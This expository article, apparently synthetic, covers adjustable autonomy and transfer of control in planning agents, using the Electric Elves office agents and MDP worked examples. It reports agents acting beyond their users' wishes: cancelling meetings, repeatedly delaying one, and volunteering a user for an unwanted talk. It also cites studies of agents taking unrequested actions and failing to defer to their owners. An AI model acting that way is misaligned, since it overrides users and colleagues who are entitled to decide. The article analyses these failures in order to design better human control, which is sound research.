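# Designing autonomy and human control for multi-agent planning systems

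## The design problem: team results and user control

Adjustable autonomy is a way of designing software so that the share of decisions an agent makes by itself changes with the situation. The agent makes some decisions alone, hands others to a person, and may take a decision back if the person does not answer. The NASA paper *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) gave an early definition, describing systems that move between many levels of autonomy while they run. The user, another system or the agent itself can change the level. Adjusting autonomy is harder when the user belongs to a team, because consulting one person then takes up other people's time.

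Suppose five people have a meeting at three o'clock, and each has a software agent that manages their calendar. Shortly before three, four are on their way, but the agent of the fifth, Ana, cannot tell whether she will come. It could tell the others to expect her or to start without her, delay the meeting by 15 minutes, or message Ana and wait for a reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, built agents that had to make this choice daily in a research group, and found it the hardest decision they gave the agents.

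Ana knows best whether she is coming to the meeting, so a good decision probably means asking her. But every question interrupts her, and an agent that asks about every meeting saves her little time. Meanwhile, her colleagues want to know whether to begin. The wait cost is what the team loses while a decision is unmade, and here it grows with each minute and each person in the room. According to Scerri and colleagues, earlier designers weighed the quality of the decision against the interruption but left out the effect on the waiting colleagues.

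### Outcome, control and influence

A planning agent is software that chooses a sequence of actions, for itself or for others, to reach a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys competing definitions of "agent" and shows that the word alone has no standard meaning. Team outcome means the value of the joint result to everyone in the team, as the designer measures it. The designer therefore decides how Ana's irritation compares with ten lost minutes for her colleagues.

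User control is a person's power to settle a decision, including the power to stop or reverse the agent. User influence is a person's effect on a decision that the agent still makes. Suppose Ana tells her agent that she dislikes late afternoons. The agent weighs her preference with those of the other four people and moves the meeting to half past four. Ana had influence because her remark would have changed the result if the weights had been slightly different, but she had control only if she could also refuse the new time. A person can also have control without influence. For example, someone with only an off-switch can stop an agent but has no say in what it does while it runs.

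### The meeting as a Markov decision process

Designers often write such a problem down as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, chances and rewards from which a computer can find the best action in each state. A state contains whatever bears on the next choice: the time left before the meeting, Ana's location, how often the meeting has already moved, whether she has replied. The actions are to ask, wait, postpone, or announce that she will or will not attend. The chances give the probability of each state that may follow an action; after "ask", for instance, Ana may reply within the next few minutes or stay silent. The rewards put numbers on the results, positive for a meeting that goes ahead with her and negative for lost time, postponements and interruptions. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state, so anything in the past that still matters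 has to be part of it. The value of a state *s* is then

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

that is, the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may come next, for the best available action. Working back from the deadline, the computer obtains a policy, which names one action for every state. Scerri and colleagues needed 2,800 states for a single meeting, largely because they divided time so finely.

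In an example with invented rewards, a correct announcement earns 10, a wrong one earns −20, and the agent estimates a 70% chance that Ana is coming. Announcing at once that she will come has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The agent could instead ask her and hold the room for five minutes, which subtracts 1 from the reward for each of the four colleagues. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one on a handheld device. They assume that replies arrive at a constant rate, which gives a 63% chance of a reply within five minutes from a workstation and an 8% chance from a handheld.

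With Ana at her desk, asking is worth 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 1 − 4, or about 2.7, so the agent should ask. With Ana on the handheld, the same calculation gives −2.3, so the agent should announce. If eight colleagues are in the room, the agent should not keep them waiting for her answer even when she is at her desk. The agent can also postpone. If the nuisance of a fifteen-minute delay reduces the value to the team by 2, and the agent asks Ana during the delay, the value with Ana at her desk rises to about 7.6, because she will very likely reply before anyone has to wait. An action like this, which changes what teammates expect in order to gain time, is a coordination change.

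### Early rules for one agent and one user

By the late 1990s designers already had rules for transfer of control, the handing of one decision from an agent to a person or back. The most fully worked out rested on expected utility. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. From the words of a message, a text classifier estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. Acting then has the expected utility

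p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted),

and doing nothing has a utility of the same form. The two are equal at a threshold p* = L / (L + B), where L is the loss from unwanted help and B the benefit of wanted help, each measured against doing nothing. Asking the user is usually worth less than acting when the user wants the help, and does less damage when they don't. So the agent does nothing at low values of *p*, asks in a middle band and acts above it. The limits shift with context: the more deeply a user is absorbed in another task, the costlier unwanted help becomes, and the surer the agent must be before it acts.

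Alerts can follow the same reasoning. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, estimate what a user would lose by waiting until their next routine inbox check to read a message, and subtract the expected loss from interrupting them now. The system sends the alert if the difference is positive.

These calculations count harms and benefits to one user, and they assume that silence does little harm. If a user ignored LookOut's question, it eventually made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That suits one person at a desk, but if Ana's agent did the same, four people would still be sitting in the room without news. A designer could add their time to the calculation, and the MDP above also maximises expected utility. But Scerri and colleagues point out that once waiting does real harm, the probability that the user wants help is no longer enough to decide whether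 to act or ask.

A simpler rule, which they trace to Gunderson and Martin in 1999, hands over control whenever the agent's uncertainty is high. An agent that is 70% sure Ana will attend would then act the same way whether two colleagues or twenty were waiting. The rule also ignores the stakes for the user. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) find the same fault in language-model agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Their agent instead considers each possible answer to a question, estimates how much better its best action would be on average once it had the answer, and asks only if that gain exceeds the user's effort. They tested the method on a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With the smallest penalty they report for that game, 0.01 per question, the method reached a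 utility of 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best-tuned threshold.

That advantage has not carried over everywhere. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested an adapted version with eight language models on customer-service tasks. It used slightly more of the user's attention than unrestricted asking did (30.7 against 29.5 on a 100-point scale) and earned slightly less task reward. A plain cap of one to three questions reduced use of the user's attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned without a limit. Both of these newer experiments still involve only one user, who replies when asked, and nobody else is waiting for the reply.

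Another rule is to ask a person whenever a mistake could do serious harm. Scerri and colleagues attribute it to the NASA group, although the Mars paper itself emphasizes that people should be able to step in at any level but should seldom have to. Dorais and colleagues argue that a rover able to call on a human for help is easier to build than one that must handle every situation alone. In Ana's case, the rule guards against a wrong decision but doesn't account for the harm of delay. The agent asks about important meetings because wrongly cancelling one does more harm. But these meetings also tend to have the most people waiting, and the rule would hold them up longest.

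Under each of these rules, the agent chooses once whether to act or to hand over the decision and wait. Scerri and colleagues first built their office system, Electric Elves, this way, and it left people in meeting rooms waiting for replies that never came. So they switched to planned sequences of transfers of control with time limits.

### What the agent does not know about its user

Every such calculation depends on a user model, the agent's assumptions about the person it may ask. These assumptions are uncertain in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of uncertainty can be useless for another.

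Ana may not answer, or may answer too late. An agent that emails her a question may not learn whether she has read it. Response times also depend on the question. Users of Electric Elves took about two days to decide whether to give a research talk. Designers can forecast part of this. *Coordinates* (2002) describes a system that uses calendar entries and other evidence to estimate whether someone is attending a meeting, and from that, how disruptive an interruption is likely to be. But even if such a system predicts that Ana is free at three, she may not reply.

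Her answer may also be poor. Scerri and colleagues define the expected quality of a decision as the worth of each possible decision multiplied by its probability. For meetings, they estimated that the user's decisions ranged from about as good as the agent's to ten times better. Their working system went further and assumed that any answer a user gave was correct. That assumption is reasonable for questions about the user's own plans but less safe elsewhere. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) note in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that when the material is too complex for users to follow, their involvement can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

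People also depart from plans they have agreed to. The Electric Elves agents assumed that a user who asked for a fifteen-minute delay would arrive at the new time. Ana can ask for that delay promptly and in good faith, then meet someone in the corridor and arrive later than she said, at half past. A time limit on her reply would not prevent this extra delay.

The agent may also not know what the user wants. Horvitz's *p* represents this uncertainty, which has had the most attention in recent work on language-model agents. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent keeps a weighted set of guesses about the user's intent and accounts for the possibility that the user will reject and correct its action. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading guess, so a weight of 0.6 implies a 40% chance. This approximation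 takes little computation, but it uses the agent's confidence to estimate the user's satisfaction, so an agent that is confidently wrong will predict few corrections. Users may also care about who decides. Several Electric Elves users wanted to make certain decisions themselves, and an agent that decided for them would not satisfy that wish even if it predicted their choices perfectly.

### Autonomy as a design choice

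Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role that the user plays. Their scale has five levels, which the meeting agent can illustrate.

| Level | User's role | The meeting agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Ana runs her own schedule; the agent helps on request and makes suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Ana and the agent both plan and edit; she can take over its work at any time |
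| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and seeks her views; she can comment and pause it, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a new time and turns to her only for a confirmation or to clear an obstacle |
| 5 | Observer | The agent moves the meeting; she can read its log and switch it off |

At level 3, Ana has a good deal of influence over the plan, but her control may be limited to pausing. At level 5, she can still switch the system off but no longer has influence over the plan.

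Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers let an agent operate without its user, and they treat this as a decision separate from what the agent can do. Developers may require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple tasks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly argues that an assessment of capability informs the level of autonomy an organisation allows but does not determine it.

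*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead defines autonomy as a limit of capability, the most complex kind of task that an agent completes reliably without help. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for their own scale measures something similar. An evaluator starts with no user involvement, adds it until the agent passes its tasks, and assigns the level based on how much help the agent needed. A capable agent could therefore be rated level 5 even if its developers had designed it to seek approval.

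The distinction is still useful because a designer can require an agent to get approval even for tasks it could complete alone. But capability matters when the agent itself must decide when to hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested language-model agents with access to email, files and a command line, and judged that they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. Instructing such an agent to "ask when unsure" may therefore not make it do so. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) finds a related gap: neither Feng and colleagues nor the surrounding literature systematically explains which technical methods move an agent up or down the scale.

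The scale is limited for teams because it defines the user as whoever issues the request. This leaves out Ana's colleagues, although they have to wait for her decision. Moving her agent from level 5 to level 4 gives Ana a veto over a new meeting time, but four other people's afternoon plans then depend on how soon she checks her phone.

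## Electric Elves: office agents that decided when to ask their users

Electric Elves was a team of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used every day from June 2000. Each member had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents, nine of them Fridays. The others included a flight tracker, a scheduler and two programs that matched people to tasks and to others with similar research interests.

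A Friday estimated its user's location from their calendar, their computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, the agent sent a message to their workstation, phone or handheld and offered to cancel the meeting, delay it or let the others begin. It then passed the answer to the other Fridays, which told their own users. The agents chose the speaker for the weekly research meeting by auction, with each Friday bidding according to whether its user was able and willing to talk. They also ordered lunch by fax.

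### Rules learned from examples

The first Fridays learned from their users when to ask. At each decision, the agent recorded about a dozen facts, such as the time of the meeting, the number of attendees and the user's location. It then asked what the user wanted to do and whether it could decide such cases alone in future. A learning program called C4.5 used the answers to build two decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests that end in a recommendation. One tree was used to select the action, and the other to determine whether the agent should consult the user first.

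Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, tried this with five people for two weeks and reported on two of them. One user's agent made no further mistakes after ten meetings, so the user let it make every decision. The other user chose a different response for each meeting, so the agent kept guessing wrong and the user didn't let it decide anything. Adjusting the agent's autonomy to its record seems sensible, but the records covered only 20 decisions for the first user and 10 for the second, too few to show how the agent would handle a rare case with serious consequences.

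The early Fridays also waited indefinitely for a reply when the second tree recommended asking the user. The designers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on the first tree. This version was then used around the clock, and Scerri and colleagues list four failures that followed.

Milind Tambe, one of the designers, had a Friday agent that cancelled a meeting with his division's director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. *Electric Elves*, an early report on the system by Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues (2000), suggests why wrong cancellations could happen. The learning algorithm, C4.5, ignores how serious an error is, so it counts wrongly cancelling the director's meeting the same as wrongly delaying a chat by five minutes. An agent that learns this way can be right nearly all the time and still do serious damage in the few cases it gets wrong.

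David Pynadath's agent, Friday, cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when he didn't reply within five minutes. The agent had learned a rule to consult him in such cases, so there was already reason to doubt its own decision. His silence provided no new information about his plans, but the agent acted on that decision anyway. Postponing the meeting would have disrupted the group much less and given him more time to reply.

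Another Friday agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It applied a learned rule correctly each time. Each delay was a small nuisance, but the agent did not account for how the delays added up for the other participants. It would have had to look several steps ahead and choose one long delay instead.

In the fourth case, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It had asked him, received no answer in time and fallen back on a rule it had learned from a few examples. If such decisions take two days on average and replies arrive at a constant rate, fewer than one request in 500 would get an answer within five minutes, so asking gave him little real chance to decide. A time limit that suits a question about the next meeting can take away the user's control over a decision that needs longer.

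### Strategies with several transfers of control

The designers then replaced the single hand-over with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of transfers with time limits and steps that allow more time for a decision. In the notation, H gives the decision to the human, A lets the agent decide, and D is a coordination change, usually a postponement. The earliest Fridays used H whenever they asked their users, and waited indefinitely for an answer. The version that produced the four failures used H(5)A, which meant asking, waiting up to five minutes, and deciding if no answer came. A longer strategy, HDHA, means asking, postponing the meeting if no answer comes, waiting again, and deciding if there is still no answer.

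To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility (EU) of each one from four elements:

- **Decision quality**, q_H for the human and q_A for the agent. Quality can change over time, but the formulas below treat it as fixed.
- **Response probability**, p(t), the probability density of a reply at time t. S(t) is the chance that no reply has come by then.
- **Wait cost**, W(t), the team's total loss if the decision is still open at time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, when the delay has done all the damage it can.
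- **Coordination change**, with a value v and a cost k. A postponement moves the team back by v minutes on the wait-cost curve and immediately costs k in inconvenience.

A decision at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost up to that time. If the agent acts at once,

EU(A) = q_A − W(0).

If it waits for the human, the reply may come at any moment, so each moment counts in proportion to its probability:

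EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ p(t) · [ q_H − W(t) ] dt.

With a time limit T, the integral runs only as far as T, and a second term covers the cases in which no reply has come and the agent decides:

EU(H(T)A) = ∫₀^T p(t) · [ q_H − W(t) ] dt + S(T) · [ q_A − W(T) ].

Suppose the agent also postpones the meeting at time Δ. By then the team has lost W(Δ), and the postponement does not give that back. Afterwards the cost grows from an earlier point on the curve, Δ − v. At a later time t the team has therefore lost a further W(t − v) − W(Δ − v), as well as k, which makes the total loss

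L(t) = W(Δ) − W(Δ − v) + W(t − v) + k.

The whole strategy is then worth

EU(HDHA) = ∫₀^Δ p(t) · [ q_H − W(t) ] dt + ∫_Δ^T p(t) · [ q_H − L(t) ] dt + S(T) · [ q_A − L(T) ].

The signs here follow the table of formulas in the article by Scerri and colleagues; its running text reverses two of them.

### A meeting worked through

Suppose again that Ana's agent cannot tell whether she is coming to the three o'clock meeting. In this invented example, a decision by Ana is worth 10 and a decision by the agent is worth 6. She replies at a constant rate, after five minutes on average. The team's wait cost after t minutes is W(t) = 0.1t², so the first minute adds 0.1 and the tenth adds 1.9. The deadline is too far off to matter.

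Acting at once is worth 6. Waiting for as long as Ana takes is worth 10 minus the average penalty for waiting. If her response times are exponential with a mean of five minutes, the average of t² is 2 × 5² = 50, so the average penalty is 5 and waiting is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Asking Ana without a time limit is therefore worse than not asking her, even though she is a much better judge of her own plans than the agent is.

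The agent should stop waiting when the wait cost begins to rise faster than the expected gain from waiting. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 per minute and each improves the decision by 4, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per minute. The wait cost rises at a rate of 0.2t per minute, which reaches 0.8 at t = 4, so the agent should take control back after four minutes. Ana has a 55% chance of replying by then, and a reply within that time is worth 9.57 on average after subtracting the wait cost. In the other 45% of cases the agent decides for itself, which is worth 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. The whole strategy is worth about 7.25.

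If Ana has not replied after the first four minutes, the agent can also postpone the meeting by four minutes, at a cost of 0.5. The 1.6 is lost, but the wait cost starts again from the bottom of the curve. Because Ana's replies arrive at a constant rate, the agent faces the same problem as at the start, and another four-minute wait is worth 7.25. Subtracting 1.6 and 0.5 leaves about 5.15, compared with 4.4 for deciding immediately. This gain of 0.75 applies only in the 45% of cases where she has not replied, so postponing raises the value of the whole strategy to about 7.58.

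A second postponement with the same penalty would raise it to 7.73, and an unlimited number to 7.86. By these figures, the agent should always postpone again. If it kept assuming a five-minute average response, it would keep postponing for a user who had gone home. An agent that weighs consequences carefully can therefore still repeat the failure with the 50 delays, unless the penalty for postponing rises. If the penalty doubled each time, Ana's agent should postpone twice and then decide.

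The example also shows why a five-minute limit could look harmless in tests. Here it is worth 7.21, almost as much as the best limit. But suppose the agent's own decision is worth −20 because it would probably cancel an important meeting by mistake. The five-minute limit is then worth −2.4, while waiting indefinitely for Ana is still worth 5.

If the wait cost rises at a steady rate of c per minute, the agent should wait until Ana answers when c is below 0.8, and act without asking when c is above 0.8. Waiting still brings 0.8 per minute, so the comparison is the same at every moment. At c = 0.5, waiting without limit is worth 7.5, waiting four minutes 6.83 and acting at once 6. At c = 1 the order reverses, with values of 5, 5.45 and 6. With decision quality fixed, a time limit helps only if each extra minute does more harm than the last, or if a long silence makes a reply less likely.

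### When to take control back and when to postpone

Scerri and colleagues state three lemmas about strategies of this kind. By the first, a strategy that leaves the user in charge improves if the agent eventually takes back control and decides, provided that at some moment before the deadline the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over the agent's. For Ana's meeting this is true from the beginning, because waiting for her loses 5 on average and her judgement adds only 4. The condition determines only whether the agent should ever take over. The minute-by-minute comparison gives the right moment, which in the example is four minutes later.

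Under the second lemma, a strategy should include a coordination change exactly when the change reduces the expected wait cost by more than the change itself costs. Postponing is most useful with people who reply neither very quickly nor very slowly. If Ana usually answers within a minute, she will probably answer before the postponement saves anyone much time. If she is using a handheld and takes an hour on average, the chance that she replies during four extra minutes is only about 6%. With an improvement of 4 per reply, the expected gain is about 0.26, which is less than the postponement's cost of 0.5.

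The third lemma shows that, for any number of postponements, some combination of response times, wait costs and decision qualities makes exactly that number the best. No single strategy is therefore best in every case, and a longer one is not always better, even in a team. Sometimes the agent should hand over the decision once and take no further action.

To see how often longer strategies are best, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with wait costs that grew exponentially, and computed the best strategy for each group. In 70% of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. When wait costs grew very slowly, the agent usually gave the decision to the best decision-maker and waited. When they grew fast, the agent gave that decision-maker a short time and then acted itself. Between these extremes, strategy length varied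 much more but usually stayed below eight actions. The 70% figure depends on the ranges they drew the groups from, so it does not estimate how often a real office would need such strategies.

The researchers also compared the model with an earlier experiment on remotely operated robots. In that experiment, performance fell the longer the operator neglected a robot, but it fell less for robots with more autonomy. The model produced curves of the same general shape. This is some evidence that the general approach applies outside offices, but it is limited because the researchers mapped the four robot control systems onto strategies after the experiment.

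### The system in daily use

The formulas assume that the user stays in one place, but people in the office moved around, which changed how quickly they responded. So the designers used a Markov decision process whose states included the user's location, which let an agent switch strategy when its user left their desk.

Its rewards correspond to the terms of the model. The agent lost reward for moving a meeting from its original time. The amount depended on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how often the meeting had already moved. The penalty for a fourth delay was infinite, which effectively forbade it. The agent also lost reward for the time its user would probably keep others waiting, and for each message it sent the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for one shown on the workstation screen. It gained reward if the meeting took place, and more if its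 user attended.

Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of a resulting policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, the agent asks what to do. At the starting time, it continues to wait for a reply. If the user is still absent five minutes later, the agent delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. The user therefore has ten minutes to decide before the agent acts in the interests of the people waiting.

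Scerri and colleagues checked the policies against the simpler formulas for users who stayed where they were. The table gives the expected utility of four strategies under the formulas, followed by the sequence that the MDP policy chose. "Small" means a small meeting where the user takes an active part, and "large" means a large one where the user mainly listens.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | MDP policy |
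|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

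The enormous losses under H come from the assumption that wait costs grow exponentially and don't reflect how much a late researcher disrupts a meeting, so the HA column is more informative. Asking with a time limit is worth almost three times as much as acting at once when the user is in the office before a small meeting, but it adds nothing when the user is away from the department and the meeting is large. Postponing the meeting after asking makes little difference in most rows and is clearly harmful when the user is away, as expected from the second lemma.

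The policies match the best strategies in the table if one ignores the postponements at the start of many policies. Scerri and colleagues explain these as a way to reduce uncertainty before asking, which the formulas don't include. But these postponements still inconvenience the team, so ignoring them is a substantial omission. The comparison is also between two calculations that rest on similar assumptions. It shows that the designers implemented their model faithfully, but not whether users or their colleagues were better off.

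From June to December 2000, ten people relied heavily on the system, and its agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half the meetings were moved or did not take place, including regular meetings that they cancelled because of travel. Agents usually made at least half of a user's delays on their own. Chalupsky and colleagues report 1,128 monitored meetings and 285 changes of time, of which agents made 230 and people made 55. The two counts presumably differ in period or definition, since about half the meetings moved in the first and a quarter in the second. In both, agents made a large share of the decisions while people continued to intervene.

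None of the four kinds of failure happened again after the MDP replaced the learned rules. Because the MDP penalized wrong cancellations heavily, an agent asked before cancelling, and when its judgement was poor it could postpone the meeting to give the user more time. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. The absence of repeated delays was partly guaranteed in advance, though, because the agents could not delay a meeting more than three times.

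It is harder to judge whether the team as a whole did better. Group members sent each other very few emails about late arrivals, and Chalupsky and colleagues report that people spent less time waiting in meeting rooms. But there was no comparison group working without the agents over the same period, and neither publication gives a figure for the time saved. The users, who included Tambe, Pynadath and Scerri, belonged to the research group that built the system. They had more patience with it and understood it better than most office workers would.

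The auctions for speakers show that an agent does not always need a method as elaborate as an MDP. Of the eight auctions that Chalupsky and colleagues list, the system settled six without help, and people intervened in the other two because of special circumstances, such as a visitor. The harm from waiting and the flow of bids varied little between auctions, so the same strategy suited them all. Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP code with three lines that waited for a while and then closed the auction. On the records of three past auctions, the short program closed with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, and the MDP with 25%, 14% and 29%.

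### Requests to users peak at middling costs

Scerri and colleagues changed one reward weight at a time and counted the states in which the agent's policy was to ask its user. As the penalty for mistakes increased, the number of these states rose and then fell.

In experiments that varied the penalty for postponing a meeting, the agent relied on the user most at intermediate values, where postponing might or might not be worthwhile. It asked little when the penalty was low, because it could postpone freely and a mistake did little harm. It also asked little when the penalty was high, because it could safely rule out a postponement and announce that the user would not attend.

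The penalty for colleagues' waiting time produced the same pattern for a different reason. If their time counts for little, the agent's errors do little harm and its own decision is good enough. If their time counts for a lot, the agent cannot risk a slow reply, so it acts even when its judgement is poor. The worked example shows only this second effect, because it keeps the agent's decision quality fixed at 6. In that example, doubling the waiting penalty to 0.2t² cuts the best time limit from four minutes to two.

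A designer who wants the agents to respect colleagues' time may raise the weight on waiting, but past a certain point this takes decisions away from the user. The agent then decides alone when the stakes are highest, even though it is no better informed than before. Users of Electric Elves could write constraints that forbade the agent to act alone on particular decisions, but they did not set the weights.

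The counts cover states in the policy, some of which may hardly ever occur, so the number of messages people receive need not show the same peak. Small changes in the weights made little difference to the policy near the settings that the group used. The policy was less stable elsewhere, especially when Scerri and colleagues varied the value of holding a meeting without the user. When they increased the average response time, the agent asked in many states up to a certain point, then switched fairly suddenly to asking in very few. An error in the estimated response time could therefore have little effect on the policy for one user but change it almost completely for another.

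### What the agents assumed, and how people adapted

The agents treated every reply as correct, which overstates the value of asking. If Ana's answers were worth 7 instead of 10, for example, the agent should wait one minute for her instead of four.

Each agent also planned one decision at a time. In practice, a person may face several questions at once and take longer to answer each. Suppose a second question doubles Ana's average response time to ten minutes. The best time limit falls to two minutes, and the value of asking falls to 6.37. An agent that does not account for the other question would still wait four minutes, for a value of 6.09, barely more than it would get by acting at once.

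The agents also did not take each other's plans into account. Ana's agent could not recognize that it had no need to disturb her if a colleague's agent was about to delay the meeting anyway. Scerri and colleagues left both problems to future work, and strategies for whole teams came later.

The agents needed to know where people were, so their users lost some privacy. A web page displayed each person's location so that colleagues could find them. Pynadath and colleagues acknowledged the problem but set it aside for the time being because only the research group knew the page's address. Users later said they felt they had less privacy, and giving the agents credit card numbers for lunch orders also raised a security concern. The rewards included neither privacy nor security, so a policy could be calculated as optimal for the team without counting what users gave up.

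People also changed their habits. Some began to arrive a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others had let Friday report that they were coming and felt obliged to be on time, so that they would not seem to have misled their colleagues. Pynadath and colleagues contrast this with ordinary calendar reminders, which the group had found easy to dismiss.

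The team gains from punctuality, and some of the benefit of Electric Elves may have come from this pressure rather than from good decisions by the agents. But the pressure also reduces the user's freedom, and counting autonomous decisions would not reveal that loss. It complicates the user model too, because an agent that estimates how often people arrive late is measuring behaviour it has helped to change. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reviews what went wrong and draws lessons about privacy and the social norms of the office as well as adjustable autonomy.

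## Rules and strategies that users set in advance

Some users of Electric Elves wanted some control over when their agents consulted them. They knew things about themselves that the designers didn't, for instance that they always decide for themselves if they are in the office when a meeting is due. Few users could have expressed this knowledge as rewards and probabilities, and an agent that had to learn it would make many decisions without it first. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave users a form for writing constraints, which are rules the planner must satisfy even if doing so lowers expected value.

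### Forbidden and required states and actions

On the form, the user selects states by features such as the time of the meeting or the user's location, then forbids or requires those states or particular actions in them. Under the agent's policy, the probability of reaching a state or taking an action, measured from the agent's starting state, must be 0 if it is forbidden and 1 if it is required.

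| Rule | What the policy must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state *s* | Pr(agent ever reaches *s*) = 0 | The meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action *a* in *s* | Pr(agent ever reaches *s* and takes *a* there) = 0 | Any action except "ask" while Ana is in her office at meeting time |
| Required state *s* | Pr(agent ever reaches *s*) = 1 | The colleagues know whether Ana is coming |
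| Required action *a* in *s* | Pr(agent ever reaches *s* and takes *a* there) = 1 | Sending Ana a note once the meeting has moved |

Some users forbade noon meetings to protect their lunch. Others wrote "always ask me" rules for certain situations by forbidding every action except "ask". The example requirements are invented.

When a rule forbids a state, the planner also rules out actions that would lead to it. For example, postponing an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes would put the agent in a state forbidden by the lunch rule, so the planner excludes that postponement even though the rule isn't written about postponing.

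A prohibition can spread further when rules combine. Suppose that in the last five minutes before a meeting, Ana forbids every action except asking her a question, and she also forbids questions while she is teaching. If a meeting is about to start during her class, every available action breaks a rule. The planner then treats that state as forbidden and rules out any earlier action that might lead to it, such as moving a two o'clock meeting into her three o'clock class. The permitted probability of reaching a forbidden state is zero, so even a 1% chance is enough to rule out an action. A rule against states where colleagues expect Ana and she is absent would therefore stop the agent from announcing her attendance unless she was already in the room.

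Scerri and colleagues plan under such rules by replacing the single value of a state with three entries: whether the agent might still break a prohibition from there, which requirements it is certain to meet, and the expected reward. The planner compares actions on these entries in that order, so expected reward matters only when actions do equally well on the rules. They prove that the resulting policy satisfies every rule if any policy can. When a prohibition and a requirement conflict, the prohibition takes priority, and the agent can tell the user about the conflict.

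### What happened when people wrote rules

Scerri and colleagues combined all their users' rules into a set of ten and added them one at a time to a meeting model with 2,760 states. With all ten in place, the planner could ignore 1,180 states, and the mean number of actions available in the remaining states fell from 3.289 to 2.476. The number of possible policies had about half as many digits as before. Planning took 28% less time in this model and 53% less in an enlarged one with 4,400 states.

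The rules therefore made planning faster and still left the planner many decisions. No single user was able or willing to supply ten rules, so a real agent would have had more freedom than the one in the test. The experiment measured the number of states and the planning time, but not whether users got the control they wanted or what their colleagues lost as a result.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how people without a software background use such rules by having 113 of them supervise a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. Another group, of 35 people, first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and deleting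 things.

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts than the group that had to review every action (10.9 against 18), but blocked fewer of the unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points. In 133 of the 148 cases where such an action went ahead, the participant had approved it when prompted. Yan assigned some of the later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The preference for "ask" is still clear, and it matters for teams because an "ask" rule leaves the decision open until the user replies. Yan's participants were there to answer the prompts, and no colleagues were waiting for them.

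### Strategies for disaster teams

Constraints remove options and leave the rest of the plan to the computer. In some problems, the computer also needs people to supply the outline of the plan. *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance in Multiagent Coordination* (Maheswaran, Szekely and Sanchez, 2011) describes one such problem, a simulated disaster in a park. Eight people in the field and two commanders at a base had 90 minutes to rescue the injured and repair gas, water and power stations at 15 sites. They did not know what a site held until someone had made it safe and surveyed it. Only two of the automated planners tested could handle even five sites, in a much easier version where everything was known beforehand and there were no failures or deadlines.

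A person writes the strategy as a set of threads, each naming a subteam and an ordered list of goals at particular places. The writer can also add time limits or cap the use of a skill. In one example, one person surveys four sites while two pairs repair gas and power. The five then regroup, and three of them collect the injured from three sites, with a limit of six drop-offs so that they move on to where others need them. At the end, everyone goes to the critically injured.

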